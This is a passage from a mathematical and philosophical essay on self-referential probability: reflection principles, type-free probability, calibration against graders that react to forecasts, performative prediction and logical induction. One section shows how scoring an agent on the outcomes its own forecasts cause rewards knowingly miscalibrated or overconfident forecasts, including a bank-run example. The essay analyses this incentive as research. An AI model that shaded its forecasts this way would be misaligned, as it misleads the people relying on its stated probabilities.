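$$\text{if } a \le P(\varphi) \le b, \text{ then } P\big(a \le \text{Pr}(\varphi) \le b\big) = 1.$$

No coherent $P$ can satisfy this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence $G$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\text{Pr}(G) < 1$. If $P(G) = 1$, then taking $a = b = 1$ makes the agent certain that $\text{Pr}(G) = 1$, and so certain that $G$ is false. This means $P(G) = 0$, which is a contradiction. If $P(G) < 1$, there is a rational $b$ with $P(G) \le b < 1$. The agent is then certain that $\text{Pr}(G) \le b$, and so certain of $G$. This means $P(G) = 1$, which is again a contradiction.

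Christiano and his co-authors replaced the inequalities with strict ones:

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\big(a < \text{Pr}(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

This is the probabilistic reflection principle. It lets the agent know each of its probabilities to any number of decimal places, without requiring it to be certain of the exact value. The numbers $a$ and $b$ may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1. The principle also implies a converse: if the agent gives any positive probability to $a \le \text{Pr}(\varphi) \le b$, then $a \le P(\varphi) \le b$.

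### Two sentences worked through

The sentence $G$ is still equivalent to $\text{Pr}(G) < 1$. If $P(G)$ were below 1, the new principle would still make the agent certain of $G$, so $P(G)$ must be 1. But this no longer leads to a contradiction. For each rational number below 1, the agent is certain that $\text{Pr}(G)$ exceeds it, but nothing makes the agent certain that $\text{Pr}(G)$ equals 1. Since the agent is certain of $G$, it is certain that $\text{Pr}(G)$ is less than 1. It therefore believes that $\text{Pr}(G)$ falls short of 1 by less than any positive rational number. No real number does that, so the agent's beliefs hold only in models that contain infinitesimals.

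Let $H$ be a sentence equivalent to $\text{Pr}(H) < \tfrac12$. If $P(H)$ were above one half, the agent would be certain that $\text{Pr}(H) > \tfrac12$ and so that $H$ is false, which would make $P(H) = 0$. If $P(H)$ were below one half, the agent would be certain of $H$, which would make $P(H) = 1$. Both cases are contradictory, so $P(H) = \tfrac12$. The agent is certain that $\text{Pr}(H)$ is within any positive rational distance of one half, and it assigns probability one half to $\text{Pr}(H)$ being just below one half.

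$H$ resembles the rigged grader, which passes an explanation exactly when the agent gives it less than a 50% chance of passing. The reflection principle doesn't solve the grader problem, because the grader uses the agent's actual number. If that number is exactly one half, the explanation fails, and a better-informed observer would have given it a 0% chance of passing. The agent can be unsure about $H$ only because it is unsure about an infinitesimal difference, which has no effect on the grader. The philosopher Michael Caie has used sentences of this kind to argue that rationality may require an agent to be incoherent.

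### Why such a P exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If a map assigns to each point of a set a subset of that set, the theorem guarantees, under certain conditions, that some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

The points here are the coherent probability functions that give probability 1 to every theorem of $T$. We can treat each function as an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence. Such functions exist because $T$ is consistent. Any weighted average of two of them is another, so the set is convex. It is also compact, which here means that every sequence of these functions has a subsequence that converges on every sentence.

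To each function $P$, assign the set of functions $Q$ that are right about $P$. That is, whenever $a < P(\varphi) < b$, $Q$ gives probability 1 to $a < \text{Pr}(\varphi) < b$. Kakutani's theorem needs three facts about these sets:

- At least one $Q$ is right about each $P$. Take a model of $T$ and let $\text{Pr}$ stand for $P$ in it. The axioms of $T$ don't mention $\text{Pr}$, so they still hold. Let $Q$ give probability 1 to everything that holds in this model.
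- If two functions are right about $P$, so is any average of them, because both give probability 1 to the same claims about $P$.
- Being right survives limits. Suppose that $P_n$ converges to $P$, that $Q_n$ converges to $Q$, and that each $Q_n$ is right about $P_n$. If $a < P(\varphi) < b$, then $a < P_n(\varphi) < b$ for all large enough $n$. From then on $Q_n$ gives probability 1 to $a < \text{Pr}(\varphi) < b$, and therefore so does $Q$.

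By Kakutani's theorem, some $P$ is right about itself, as the reflection principle requires. The inequalities have to be strict because of the last of the three facts. Each $P_n(\varphi)$ could be slightly below 1 while the limit is exactly 1, so $Q$ could satisfy every condition that the $Q_n$ satisfied without assigning probability 1 to $\text{Pr}(\varphi) = 1$.

### What the principle costs

The proof gives no method for computing $P$, and none exists. Suppose a program, given any sentence $\varphi$, always returned a number within one quarter of $P(\varphi)$. Let $D$ be a sentence equivalent to "the program returns less than one half for $D$". If the program returns less than one half, $T$ can verify the computation and prove $D$, so $P(D) = 1$ and the program is off by more than one half. If it returns one half or more, $T$ refutes $D$, so $P(D) = 0$ and the program is off by at least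 one half.

This argument uses only coherence, so dropping the reflection principle would not help. To show how much is possible without the principle, Mercier and colleagues go through the sentences in a fixed order, adding each one to the theory unless the sentences already there refute it, in which case they add its negation. Their function gives probability 1 to everything in the resulting theory and 0 to everything else, and mixtures of such functions give values in between. A program can approach these probabilities in the limit, but no one knows at any finite stage how close it has come. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such a function is useless to finite reasoners. Logical induction is computable, but it is coherent only in the limit.

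The construction also shows that coherence does little to constrain the agent's beliefs about its checker. If $T$ is sound, it neither proves nor refutes "the checker accepts no proof of $0=1$". Suppose nothing earlier in the order settles this sentence. Then a coherent agent is certain that the checker's theory is consistent if the sentence comes before its negation, and an equally coherent agent is certain that the theory is inconsistent if the negation comes first.

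Knowing one's own probabilities only approximately can cause worse errors than rounding. If $\text{Pr}$ refers to $P$, as we intended, then $\text{Pr}(G)$ is exactly 1 and $G$ is false, yet the agent is certain of $G$. The agent is also wrong about the size of the gap between $\text{Pr}(G)$ and 1. For each whole number $n$, it is certain that the gap is less than $1/n$. If $T$ includes the usual theory of the real numbers, the agent is also certain that the gap is at least $1/n$ for some $n$, because any number below 1 falls short of it by at least $1/n$ for some $n$.

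The agent also rejects the principle when it is stated in general form about the agent itself. Let $I$ be the sentence "$\text{Pr}$ is coherent, and for all $\varphi$, $a$ and $b$, if $a < \text{Pr}(\varphi) < b$, then $\text{Pr}$ gives this fact probability 1". Suppose $I$ holds and $\text{Pr}(G) < 1$. Then $\text{Pr}$ gives probability 1 to "$\text{Pr}(G) < 1$", which is equivalent to $G$, so $\text{Pr}(G) = 1$, a contradiction. Hence $I$ implies that $\text{Pr}(G) = 1$, which means $G$ is false. Since $P(G) = 1$, $P(I) = 0$. The agent therefore satisfies the reflection principle but is certain that it is either incoherent or violates the principle.

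The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents an impossibility result of this kind. Its author had hoped that an agent could give its own reflection principle positive probability and then strengthen its trust in itself by repeatedly conditioning on that principle, but an agent can't condition on a claim that has probability 0. The post also states, without proof, that a coherent $P$ can assign probability 1 to its own coherence and satisfy the inner version of the principle if it need not satisfy the outer one.

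The same weakness can make an agent fail at a simple task. Suppose it has to press a button on some day, and each day it presses only if it is less than certain that it will press on a later day. Suppose also that it gives pressing after some day $n$ a probability below 1. The probability of pressing after day $n+1$ can't be higher, so it is below 1 too. By the reflection principle the agent is certain of this, and therefore certain that it presses on day $n+1$. But then it is certain that it presses after day $n$, which contradicts the assumption. So on every day the agent is certain that it will press later, and it never presses. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

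Commenters on the impossibility post discussed whether a weaker inner principle could avoid such results. For each individual sentence, the outer principle already implies an inner one that tolerates a small error $\epsilon$. One commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof against the version that quantifies over all sentences with the same small $\epsilon$, but another thought the proof might rule out only something slightly stronger. They left open whether letting $\epsilon$ vary by sentence would help. Another weaker principle requires only that the agent's estimates of its own estimates be right on average. A draft proof, unvetted when posted, constructs an agent that has this property and is certain that it does.

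### Type-free probability

Philosophers call a probability predicate type-free if it applies to sentences that contain the predicate itself. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, look for basic laws that such a predicate can obey. Their basic system keeps classical logic and the usual laws for adding finitely many probabilities. It also has a rule for deriving $\text{Pr}(\varphi) = 1$ from a proof of $\varphi$. They reject the axiom that whatever has probability 1 is true, because together with this rule it leads to a contradiction much like the knower paradox.

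With this rule, an agent that reasons in such a system $S$ can show that it is certain of each theorem it proves. But if $S$ is consistent, the agent can't prove the general claim "I am certain of whatever $S$ proves". Suppose it could. Let $\varphi$ be a sentence equivalent to "$S$ proves $\varphi$, but $\text{Pr}(\varphi)$ is not 1". Then $\varphi$ contradicts the general claim, so $S$ refutes $\varphi$ and proves that $\text{Pr}(\varphi) = 0$. By the general claim again, $S$ also proves that it does not prove $\varphi$. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so $S$ has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, $S$ is therefore inconsistent.

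So if the checker enforces $S$, the agent can't even prove that it is certain of whatever the checker accepts. That claim is weaker than soundness because it concerns only the agent's confidence. In Leitgeb's earlier systems, an axiom requires certainty about theorems of the background mathematics, but not about the laws governing $\text{Pr}$. An agent in one of these systems can prove that it is certain of whatever a checker for that mathematics accepts. It can even prove the mathematics consistent, because it gives $0=1$ probability 0. But it can do so only because the axiom already assumes that the mathematics deserves trust.

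Cieśliński and colleagues show that their basic system becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "if $\text{Pr}(\varphi) = 1$, then $\text{Pr}$ gives this fact probability 1". They point out that the principle might still be true of a particular agent. The contradiction arises when the system takes the principle as an axiom, because the agent then has to be certain of its consequences. As with the reflection principle, an agent may satisfy a condition that it can't consistently be certain of satisfying.

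They also reject a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial, namely that the probability of $\varphi$, given that you give it probability $a$, is $a$. Let $G$ be a sentence equivalent to $\text{Pr}(G) < 1$. If $\text{Pr}(G) = 1$, then $G$ is false, so the principle can hold for $G$ only if the statement $\text{Pr}(G) = 1$ has probability 0. That statement is equivalent to the negation of $G$, so $G$ has probability 1. The system has now proved that $\text{Pr}(G) = 1$ and must give that statement probability 1, which contradicts the probability of 0 it gave the same statement earlier.

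Their stronger system adds a law for infinitely many cases, under which the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first $n$ numbers has it. The system is consistent but $\omega$-inconsistent, meaning that it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each particular number, that it doesn't. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency". The reflection principle is open to the same objection, since the agent's certainties about the gap between $\text{Pr}(G)$ and 1 have this form.

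Mercier and colleagues raise another objection to the same law, which they call Gaifman's condition. For each $n$, a sufficiently strong consistent theory proves that none of the first $n$ texts is an acceptable proof of $0=1$. The law therefore requires the agent to be certain, before it sees any evidence, that no text is an acceptable proof of $0=1$, and so that the checker's theory is consistent. Repeating the argument for more complex sentences makes the agent certain of every truth of arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities.

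Because the basic system requires little of the agent, it avoids these problems and has an interpretation in the ordinary whole numbers. Cieśliński and colleagues' consistency proof uses only probabilities of 0 and 1, so the system allows an agent to be certain of $H$ or of its negation, whereas the reflection principle requires $H$ to have probability one half.

### Ranges and revisions

Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth. Kripke starts with no sentences about truth classified as true or false. He then classifies them in stages, using the results already reached, until another stage adds nothing new. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is never classified. Campbell-Moore uses a similar construction on a collection of possible worlds with probabilities attached. Some sentences get only a range of probabilities, which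 can be as wide as 0 to 1.

This construction allows a form of self-knowledge that the type-free axioms rule out. Campbell-Moore argues that we should use a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name, and that introspection is consistent when stated this way. The drawback is that some sentences have no exact probability. A range from 0 to 1 avoids any contradiction over $H$, but it doesn't help an agent decide how to bet.

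*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) starts from a different theory, in which one guesses which sentences are true, uses the guess to evaluate every sentence, and takes the results as the next guess. "It is true that $0=0$" soon becomes true and stays true, while the liar keeps switching between true and false. Campbell-Moore and colleagues use probabilities to measure how often a sentence is true as this process continues. Over the finite stages, the liar is true half the time.

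The same method can handle sentences about probability if we set a sentence's probability at each stage to its frequency, the fraction of stages so far at which it was true. Suppose $G$ and $H$ both start as false. $H$ becomes true whenever its frequency is below one half and false otherwise, so it alternates and its frequency approaches one half. $G$ is true at every later stage because its frequency approaches 1 but never reaches it. The reflection principle gives the same values, and we can now explain the tiny gap below 1, since the frequency is less than 1 at every finite stage.

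Revision theories keep classical logic and the ordinary laws of probability, but they don't provide a single correct interpretation of the language. If the first infinite stage uses the limits of the earlier frequencies, $G$ gets probability exactly 1 there, and the next evaluation makes it false. Revision theorists continue the process through further infinite stages, and it is hard to justify choosing any one stage for an agent to read its beliefs from.

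## What if the claim is true or false depending on the probability the agent gives it?

The sentence $H$ is a logician's construction, but a developer can create the same problem with one line of code. The rigged grader passes an explanation exactly when $p < 0.5$, where the forecast $p$ is the probability the agent gives to passing. The right forecast would be 1 for an explanation that passes and 0 for one that fails, so every forecast is wrong by at least one half. Even an agent that knows the rule perfectly can't give a forecast that is still right after the grader has read it.

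### Calibration over many forecasts

With this grader, the agent can't be calibrated even over a thousand explanations if we check each forecast value separately. The explanations it gives a 49% chance all pass, and those it gives a 51% chance all fail. An agent that alternates between the two forecasts looks calibrated only if we group them as "about 50%".

In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid published the general result that every deterministic forecasting method is miscalibrated on some sequence of outcomes. Each outcome in this sequence is chosen using the method's forecast from the outcomes so far. The event happens if the forecast is below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. The evaluator doesn't have to read the forecast if it can run a copy of the method. A trained network with fixed weights and no random sampling is a deterministic method.

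Dawid had proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated in the long run. The two theorems are compatible because the Bayesian gives probability 0 to the sequence on which its forecasts are miscalibrated. The agent can therefore be wrongly certain that it will be calibrated.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that randomising restores calibration. Their forecaster draws each forecast from a distribution it has chosen. The evaluator may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but must settle the verdict before seeing the draw. The forecaster can then shrink its calibration error towards zero whatever the evaluator does.

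A short proof by Sergiu Hart treats the contest as a game with a fixed number of rounds, in which the forecaster can give only whole percentages. If the forecaster knew the evaluator's strategy, it could work out the chance of a pass in each round and forecast the nearest whole percentage. Over enough rounds it would be nearly calibrated. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the forecaster can do this well against any strategy it knows in advance, it also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

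The rigged grader breaks the rules of that game because it reads the number the agent actually drew. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a weaker kind of calibration is possible even when the evaluator sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. This kind is checked only with tests that change continuously with the forecast. That excludes a test that sorts forecasts into "below 50%" and "50% or more", because it treats 49.99% and 50% as entirely different.

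Perdomo uses an existing algorithm called K29. For each possible forecast $p$, K29 adds up the errors from earlier rounds, giving more weight to rounds whose forecasts were close to $p$. If this sum is positive for every $p$, past forecasts were too low and K29 forecasts 1. If it is negative for every $p$, K29 forecasts 0. Otherwise it picks a $p$ where the sum is zero, which exists because the sum varies continuously. With the rigged grader, the forecasts cluster around 0.5. The grader gives a pass when the forecast is just below 0.5 and a failure when it is just above. In a test that can barely distinguish these forecasts, they all count as roughly 50% forecasts, and they come true about half the time.

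A logical inductor behaves the same way. It is a computable procedure that keeps revising its probabilities for sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) considers a series of sentences, one for each day, each true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below $p$ on its day. The inductor's probabilities for these sentences converge to $p$. The paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Your probability should settle so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%. On any particular day, the inductor's probability is still far from the sentence's truth value of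 0 or 1. No bettor can exploit this error, because the definition allows only bets that vary continuously with the inductor's probabilities.

### A grader that responds smoothly

In these results the grader keeps its sharp threshold and we blunt the test. We could instead blunt the grader. Suppose the developers replace the threshold with a gentler penalty for confidence, so that the chance of passing is $0.9 - 0.6p$. An agent that forecasts 0 has a 90% chance of passing, and an agent that forecasts 1 has a 30% chance. A correct forecast must satisfy

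$$p = 0.9 - 0.6p,$$

which gives $p = 0.5625$. If the agent forecasts 56.25%, its chance of passing is 56.25%. This number is a fixed point, meaning a probability that remains correct after the world has reacted to it.

Let $f(p)$ be the chance of passing after the forecast $p$. If $f$ is continuous, it always has a fixed point, because $f(p)$ can't be below $p$ at $p=0$ or above it at $p=1$, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. This argument doesn't apply to the rigged grader, because its $f$ jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. If the grader flipped a coin at exactly 0.5, then 0.5 would be a fixed point. Reflective oracles, a device for agents that reason about one another, rely on this kind of randomising. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point, so the same conclusion holds for forecasts over more than two outcomes.

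Economists made this argument decades before anyone trained a grader. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, partly because people react to public forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, describes two replies from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog. Both papers used fixed-point theorems to show that a correct public forecast can exist. Perdomo points out that neither paper addressed how to find one.

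The gentle grader's fixed point is easy to find. The agent can start with any forecast, observe how often explanations pass, and use that frequency as its next forecast. From 0.9, the forecasts go to 0.36, 0.684, 0.49, 0.606 and so on. Each is on the opposite side of the fixed point, 0.5625, from the last and only 60% as far away. This method can fail if the pass rate falls more steeply as the forecast rises. Suppose a grader passes every explanation when the forecast is below 0.45 and none when it is above 0.55, and the pass rate falls in a straight line between them. The fixed point is 0.5, but an agent that starts from 0.6 will jump to 0, then to 1, and keep alternating between the two.

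In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction and gave a framework for it. In ordinary machine learning we choose a model that predicts well on data from a fixed source, but in performative prediction, deploying the model changes the source. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when we judge each model on the data that its own deployment would produce. What an agent learns to forecast depends on which of these conditions its training leads to.

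### Why rewarding accuracy can miss the fixed point

Suppose we train the agent to make its forecasts accurate. A standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. If the chance of passing is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (q-p)^2 + q(1-q).$$

If $q$ doesn't depend on the forecast, the agent controls only the first term and does best by forecasting $p = q$. Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts in this way are called proper. The guarantee assumes that the forecaster can't influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* quotes John McCarthy's explicit statement of this condition from 1956.

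 Most work on scoring rules since then, according to the same 2025 paper, has made the same assumption.

The gentle grader violates it. Substituting $q = 0.9 - 0.6p$ gives an expected score of $2.2p^2 - 2.4p + 0.9$, which is lowest at $p = 6/11$, about 0.545. The true chance of passing is then about 0.573, so the agent does best by giving a forecast it knows is nearly three percentage points too low. The lower forecast moves the true chance further from one half, making the verdict slightly more predictable, and this reduces $q(1-q)$ by more than the error adds through $(q-p)^2$.

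The gain here is tiny, 0.2455 against 0.2461 at the fixed point, but it can be larger. Suppose confidence impresses the grader, so that the chance of passing is $0.375 + 0.5p$. The only fixed point is 0.75, where the expected score is 0.1875. The forecast with the best expected score is 1, which scores 0.125, even though the true chance of passing is then 87.5%. An agent trained on this score would learn to express certainty it doesn't have.

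Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that if the world's reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts that give some outcome probability 0 or 1. For the Brier score with two outcomes, they also prove that the gap between the best forecast and the true chance is at most the steepest slope of $f$ times the forecast's distance from one half. For the gentle grader this bound is $0.6 \times 0.045$, or 0.027, which equals the gap we found. In their simulations of 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, the best forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point.

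A better scoring rule could fix this when there are two outcomes and we know how strongly forecasts can affect the verdict. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best forecast is as close to the truth as we like. But they also prove that any such rule must penalize errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might be accurate near two thirds but not near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes, in a model that also includes audits.

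Changing the training procedure looks more promising. Suppose we collect verdicts under the agent's current forecasts, train the agent to match those verdicts as if they were fixed, and repeat. The agent never gets credit for changing the verdicts, and with the gentle grader its forecast settles at 0.5625, which is performatively stable. If we instead reward the agent for the Brier score each new forecast gets on the verdicts it leads to, training also accounts for the forecast's effect on the verdict and pushes the agent towards 0.545, which is performatively optimal. The two procedures can thus produce different forecasts even with the same grader and measure of accuracy, and only training on fixed verdicts produces a correct one.

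### Forecasts that make themselves true

A grader that likes confidence can create several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, and the chance of a run after a forecast $p$ is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each correct if published. A correct forecast $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. Scoring by accuracy therefore penalizes the middle forecast but does not distinguish a probably safe bank from a probably ruined one. If the AI may also publish incorrect forecasts, it gets its best expected score, 0.054, by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

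Repeated retraining doesn't select forecasts for their score in this way, but the forecast it settles on is arbitrary. If the first forecast is below 60%, later forecasts move towards 10%, and if it is above 60%, they move towards 90%. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on how someone initialised the model.

The reversed grader, which passes whatever the agent thinks more likely than not to pass, is an extreme case. Under it, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both perfectly accurate. An agent that also wants to pass has a reason to forecast 1, but that reason comes from its goal, not from evidence.

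Calibration doesn't guarantee a good choice of forecast either. Suppose the reversed grader flips a coin when the forecast is exactly one half. An agent that always forecasts one half then passes half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, and no test can show otherwise. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, the worst any forecast could get from this grader. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every bounded test of calibration and still do at least as badly as every alternative, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

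### Can rationality require incoherence?

No forecast is correct with the original rigged grader, and philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should believe in such a case. Michael Caie argued in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) that such an agent's beliefs may have to violate the laws of probability.

To apply his argument to the grader, we score the agent on two claims, "the explanation will pass" and "the explanation will fail", and add the Brier scores. A coherent agent gives them probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Its total is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where the explanation fails and the total is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. An incoherent agent could give 0.5 to passing and 1 to failing. The explanation still fails, because the grader uses only the probability of passing, but the total falls to 0.25, so this agent is more accurate than any coherent agent could be.

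A well-known argument for coherence seems to contradict this, but it holds the facts fixed while comparing probabilities, and here the facts depend on the agent's probabilities. The argument shows that for any incoherent probabilities, some coherent ones score better however the facts turn out. For example, the coherent pair 0.25 and 0.75 scores better than 0.5 and 1 (lower is better), with 0.125 instead of 0.25 if the explanation fails and 1.125 instead of 1.25 if it passes. But an agent that switched to the coherent pair would cause the explanation to pass, so its score would worsen from 0.25 to 1.125.

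Coherent agents can also be made to lose money here, so the usual objection to incoherent agents, that they accept bets that lose money for certain, doesn't favor coherence. The incoherent agent would pay \$0.50 for a bet on passing and \$1 for a bet on failing, when only one of them can pay out \$1. Anyone who knows the grader's rule can take at least \$0.50 from a coherent agent with a single \$1 bet, by selling it a bet on passing if it gives passing a probability of 0.5 or more and buying one from it otherwise.

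Caie's standard judges an agent by the accuracy its beliefs would have if it adopted them. Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that this standard can require an agent to be wrong about what it believes, as well as incoherent. She took this as a reason to doubt the standard.

The main question is whether a belief should get credit for the facts it brings about. Caie's standard applies performative optimality to belief, and it gives a strange result even when a correct forecast exists. With the gentle grader, it ranks a belief of 0.545 above the correct 0.5625. An agent paid for accuracy may be sensible to announce 0.545, but it's hard to see how it could believe that number while knowing that the chance would then be 0.573. The alternative is to require stability, meaning that the agent's belief is still the most accurate one once the verdict is in place. This gives 0.5625 for the gentle grader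 but nothing for the rigged one, since even Caie's incoherent agent, seeing that its explanation will fail, would want to lower its 0.5 to 0. Stability seems the better standard for belief, although it leaves a rational agent with nothing correct to believe in some situations. Hilary Greaves (2013) examined a wider set of cases in which the facts depend on what an agent believes, and compared how different versions of decision theory handle them.

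### Believing oneself reliably wrong

An agent that has met the rigged grader many times will notice that its forecasts go wrong in a consistent direction. How it should respond depends on a distinction that Egan and Elga (2005) draw in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* between an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, and an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. If the agent's 80% forecasts come true as often as its 20% forecasts, its hunches are unreliable, and it should ignore them and use the overall pass rate. If its 80% forecasts come true 20% of the time, its hunches are anti-reliable but still informative, and it should reverse them.

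Egan and Elga argue that it is never rational to believe that you are an anti-expert, someone whose opinions on a subject are reliably wrong. A geologist can believe this of a colleague after reading the colleague's track record. If she discovers that the record is actually her own, she should change her opinions about geology, and then the record no longer describes the opinions she holds. Egan and Elga also prove bounds on how mistaken a person can reasonably think they are. In a simple case, a coherent agent that gives a claim probability $p$, and knows that it does, expects a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. This is never more than 0.25, so the agent can't expect to do worse than someone who always answers 50%.

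In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) disagrees about agents like us, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. This is plausible for an agent that can't correct its forecasts immediately. A trained model may learn from its record that its confidence is usually misplaced and still make the same confident forecast next time.

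The advice to change your mind works if the facts stay the same when you do, but the rigged grader responds to every correction. Philosophers have discussed cases like this since Earl Conee described one in 1982. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses a version in which a neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. She is confident that her own brain isn't in that state, and then somebody puts the device on her head and switches it on.

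Conee thought she should suspend judgment. But if she notices that she doesn't believe her brain is in the state, she can infer that it is, so to keep suspending judgment she has to avoid drawing this obvious conclusion. Roy Sorensen objected that this asks too little of a rational person. He proposed that she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however strong the evidence, much as nobody could rationally believe "it's raining and I don't believe that it's raining". Richard Jeffrey had suggested something similar for self-undermining decisions. Raleigh replies that some cases don't depend on evidence that she could reject. One example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in the thinker's mind at that moment. Anyone who believes this thought believes something false, because the state includes that belief, and the thinker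 can work this out just by reflecting.

Neither escape works well for the agent. It may have read the grader's code, and it would be unreasonable to doubt a one-line rule only because the rule is inconvenient. Suspending judgment doesn't avoid the problem either. A forecast of 50% counts as "not below 50%" and fails, and if the agent gives no number, the grader's code must still handle the missing value somehow.

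## Can a computable learner come to trust its checker and itself?

The rigged grader defeats even an agent that has worked out everything the grader's rule implies. An ordinary checker's verdicts don't depend on the agent's forecasts, but they may take far longer to compute than the agent can wait. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable method for assigning probabilities in the meantime. The resulting forecaster, called a logical inductor, gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about the checker and about its own probabilities. It revises these probabilities each day as new theorems come in.

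### Probabilities as prices

We can picture the agent as running a market. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy or sell shares at whatever price it names. If it prices "the checker accepts this proof" at 80 cents, it gives that claim a probability of 80%. We write $P_n(\varphi)$ for the price of a share in the sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$.

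The agent receives the theorems of $T$, the checker's theory, slowly. By day $n$, for example, it might have a list of every theorem that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders bet against the agent. A trader has a strategy for each day, which sets how much to buy or sell given all the prices so far, including that day's. A program must be able to write out the strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The amounts must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

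We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is compatible, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit even from sentences that $T$ never settles. Suppose the agent prices "the checker's theory is consistent" at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5 together and are worth exactly \$10 under every labelling, because exactly one of the two sentences is true. If the agent kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase indefinitely.

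Under the traditional betting argument for coherence, an agent is irrational if it accepts even one bet that it is logically bound to lose. No real agent can meet that standard, since anyone who knows a theorem that the agent doesn't can win money from it. The criterion for logical inductors is weaker because an agent can lose some bets and still satisfy it.

### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

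When there is only one trader, the agent reads that trader's strategy for the day before publishing any prices. It then looks for prices that would stay the same if it raised the price of anything the trader would buy and lowered the price of anything the trader would sell, while keeping every price between \$0 and \$1. This adjustment is continuous because the strategy is, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At that point the trader buys only at \$1 and sells only at \$0, and neither trade can make a profit. The agent needs prices it can write down exactly, so it searches for rational prices close to the fixed point. At these prices the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, and less than \$1 over all days.

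To deal with every trader at once, the agent combines them into one. It lists all programs paired with all polynomial time limits, and treats a program that overruns its limit as making no trade that day. It gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars, for every whole number $b$, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. It then adds up all the trades, giving weight $2^{-k-b}$ to the $k$th trader with budget $b$, so the combined trader can never lose more than \$2. If any single trader could gain without limit, the combined trader would too, since it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position. But the agent sets its prices so that the combined trader gains less than \$1, so no trader exploits the market.

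### Predicting the checker's verdicts

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion, usually by describing a trader that would grow rich if the property failed. For instance, each sentence's price converges to a limit, $P_\infty(\varphi)$, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence low and selling it high. The limiting prices are coherent.

The most useful property for the proof-writing agent is provability induction. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ be theorems of $T$ that a program can list in polynomial time. Then

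$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1,$$

however long the proofs of these theorems are. If $T$ refutes every sentence on the list, the prices tend to 0 instead.

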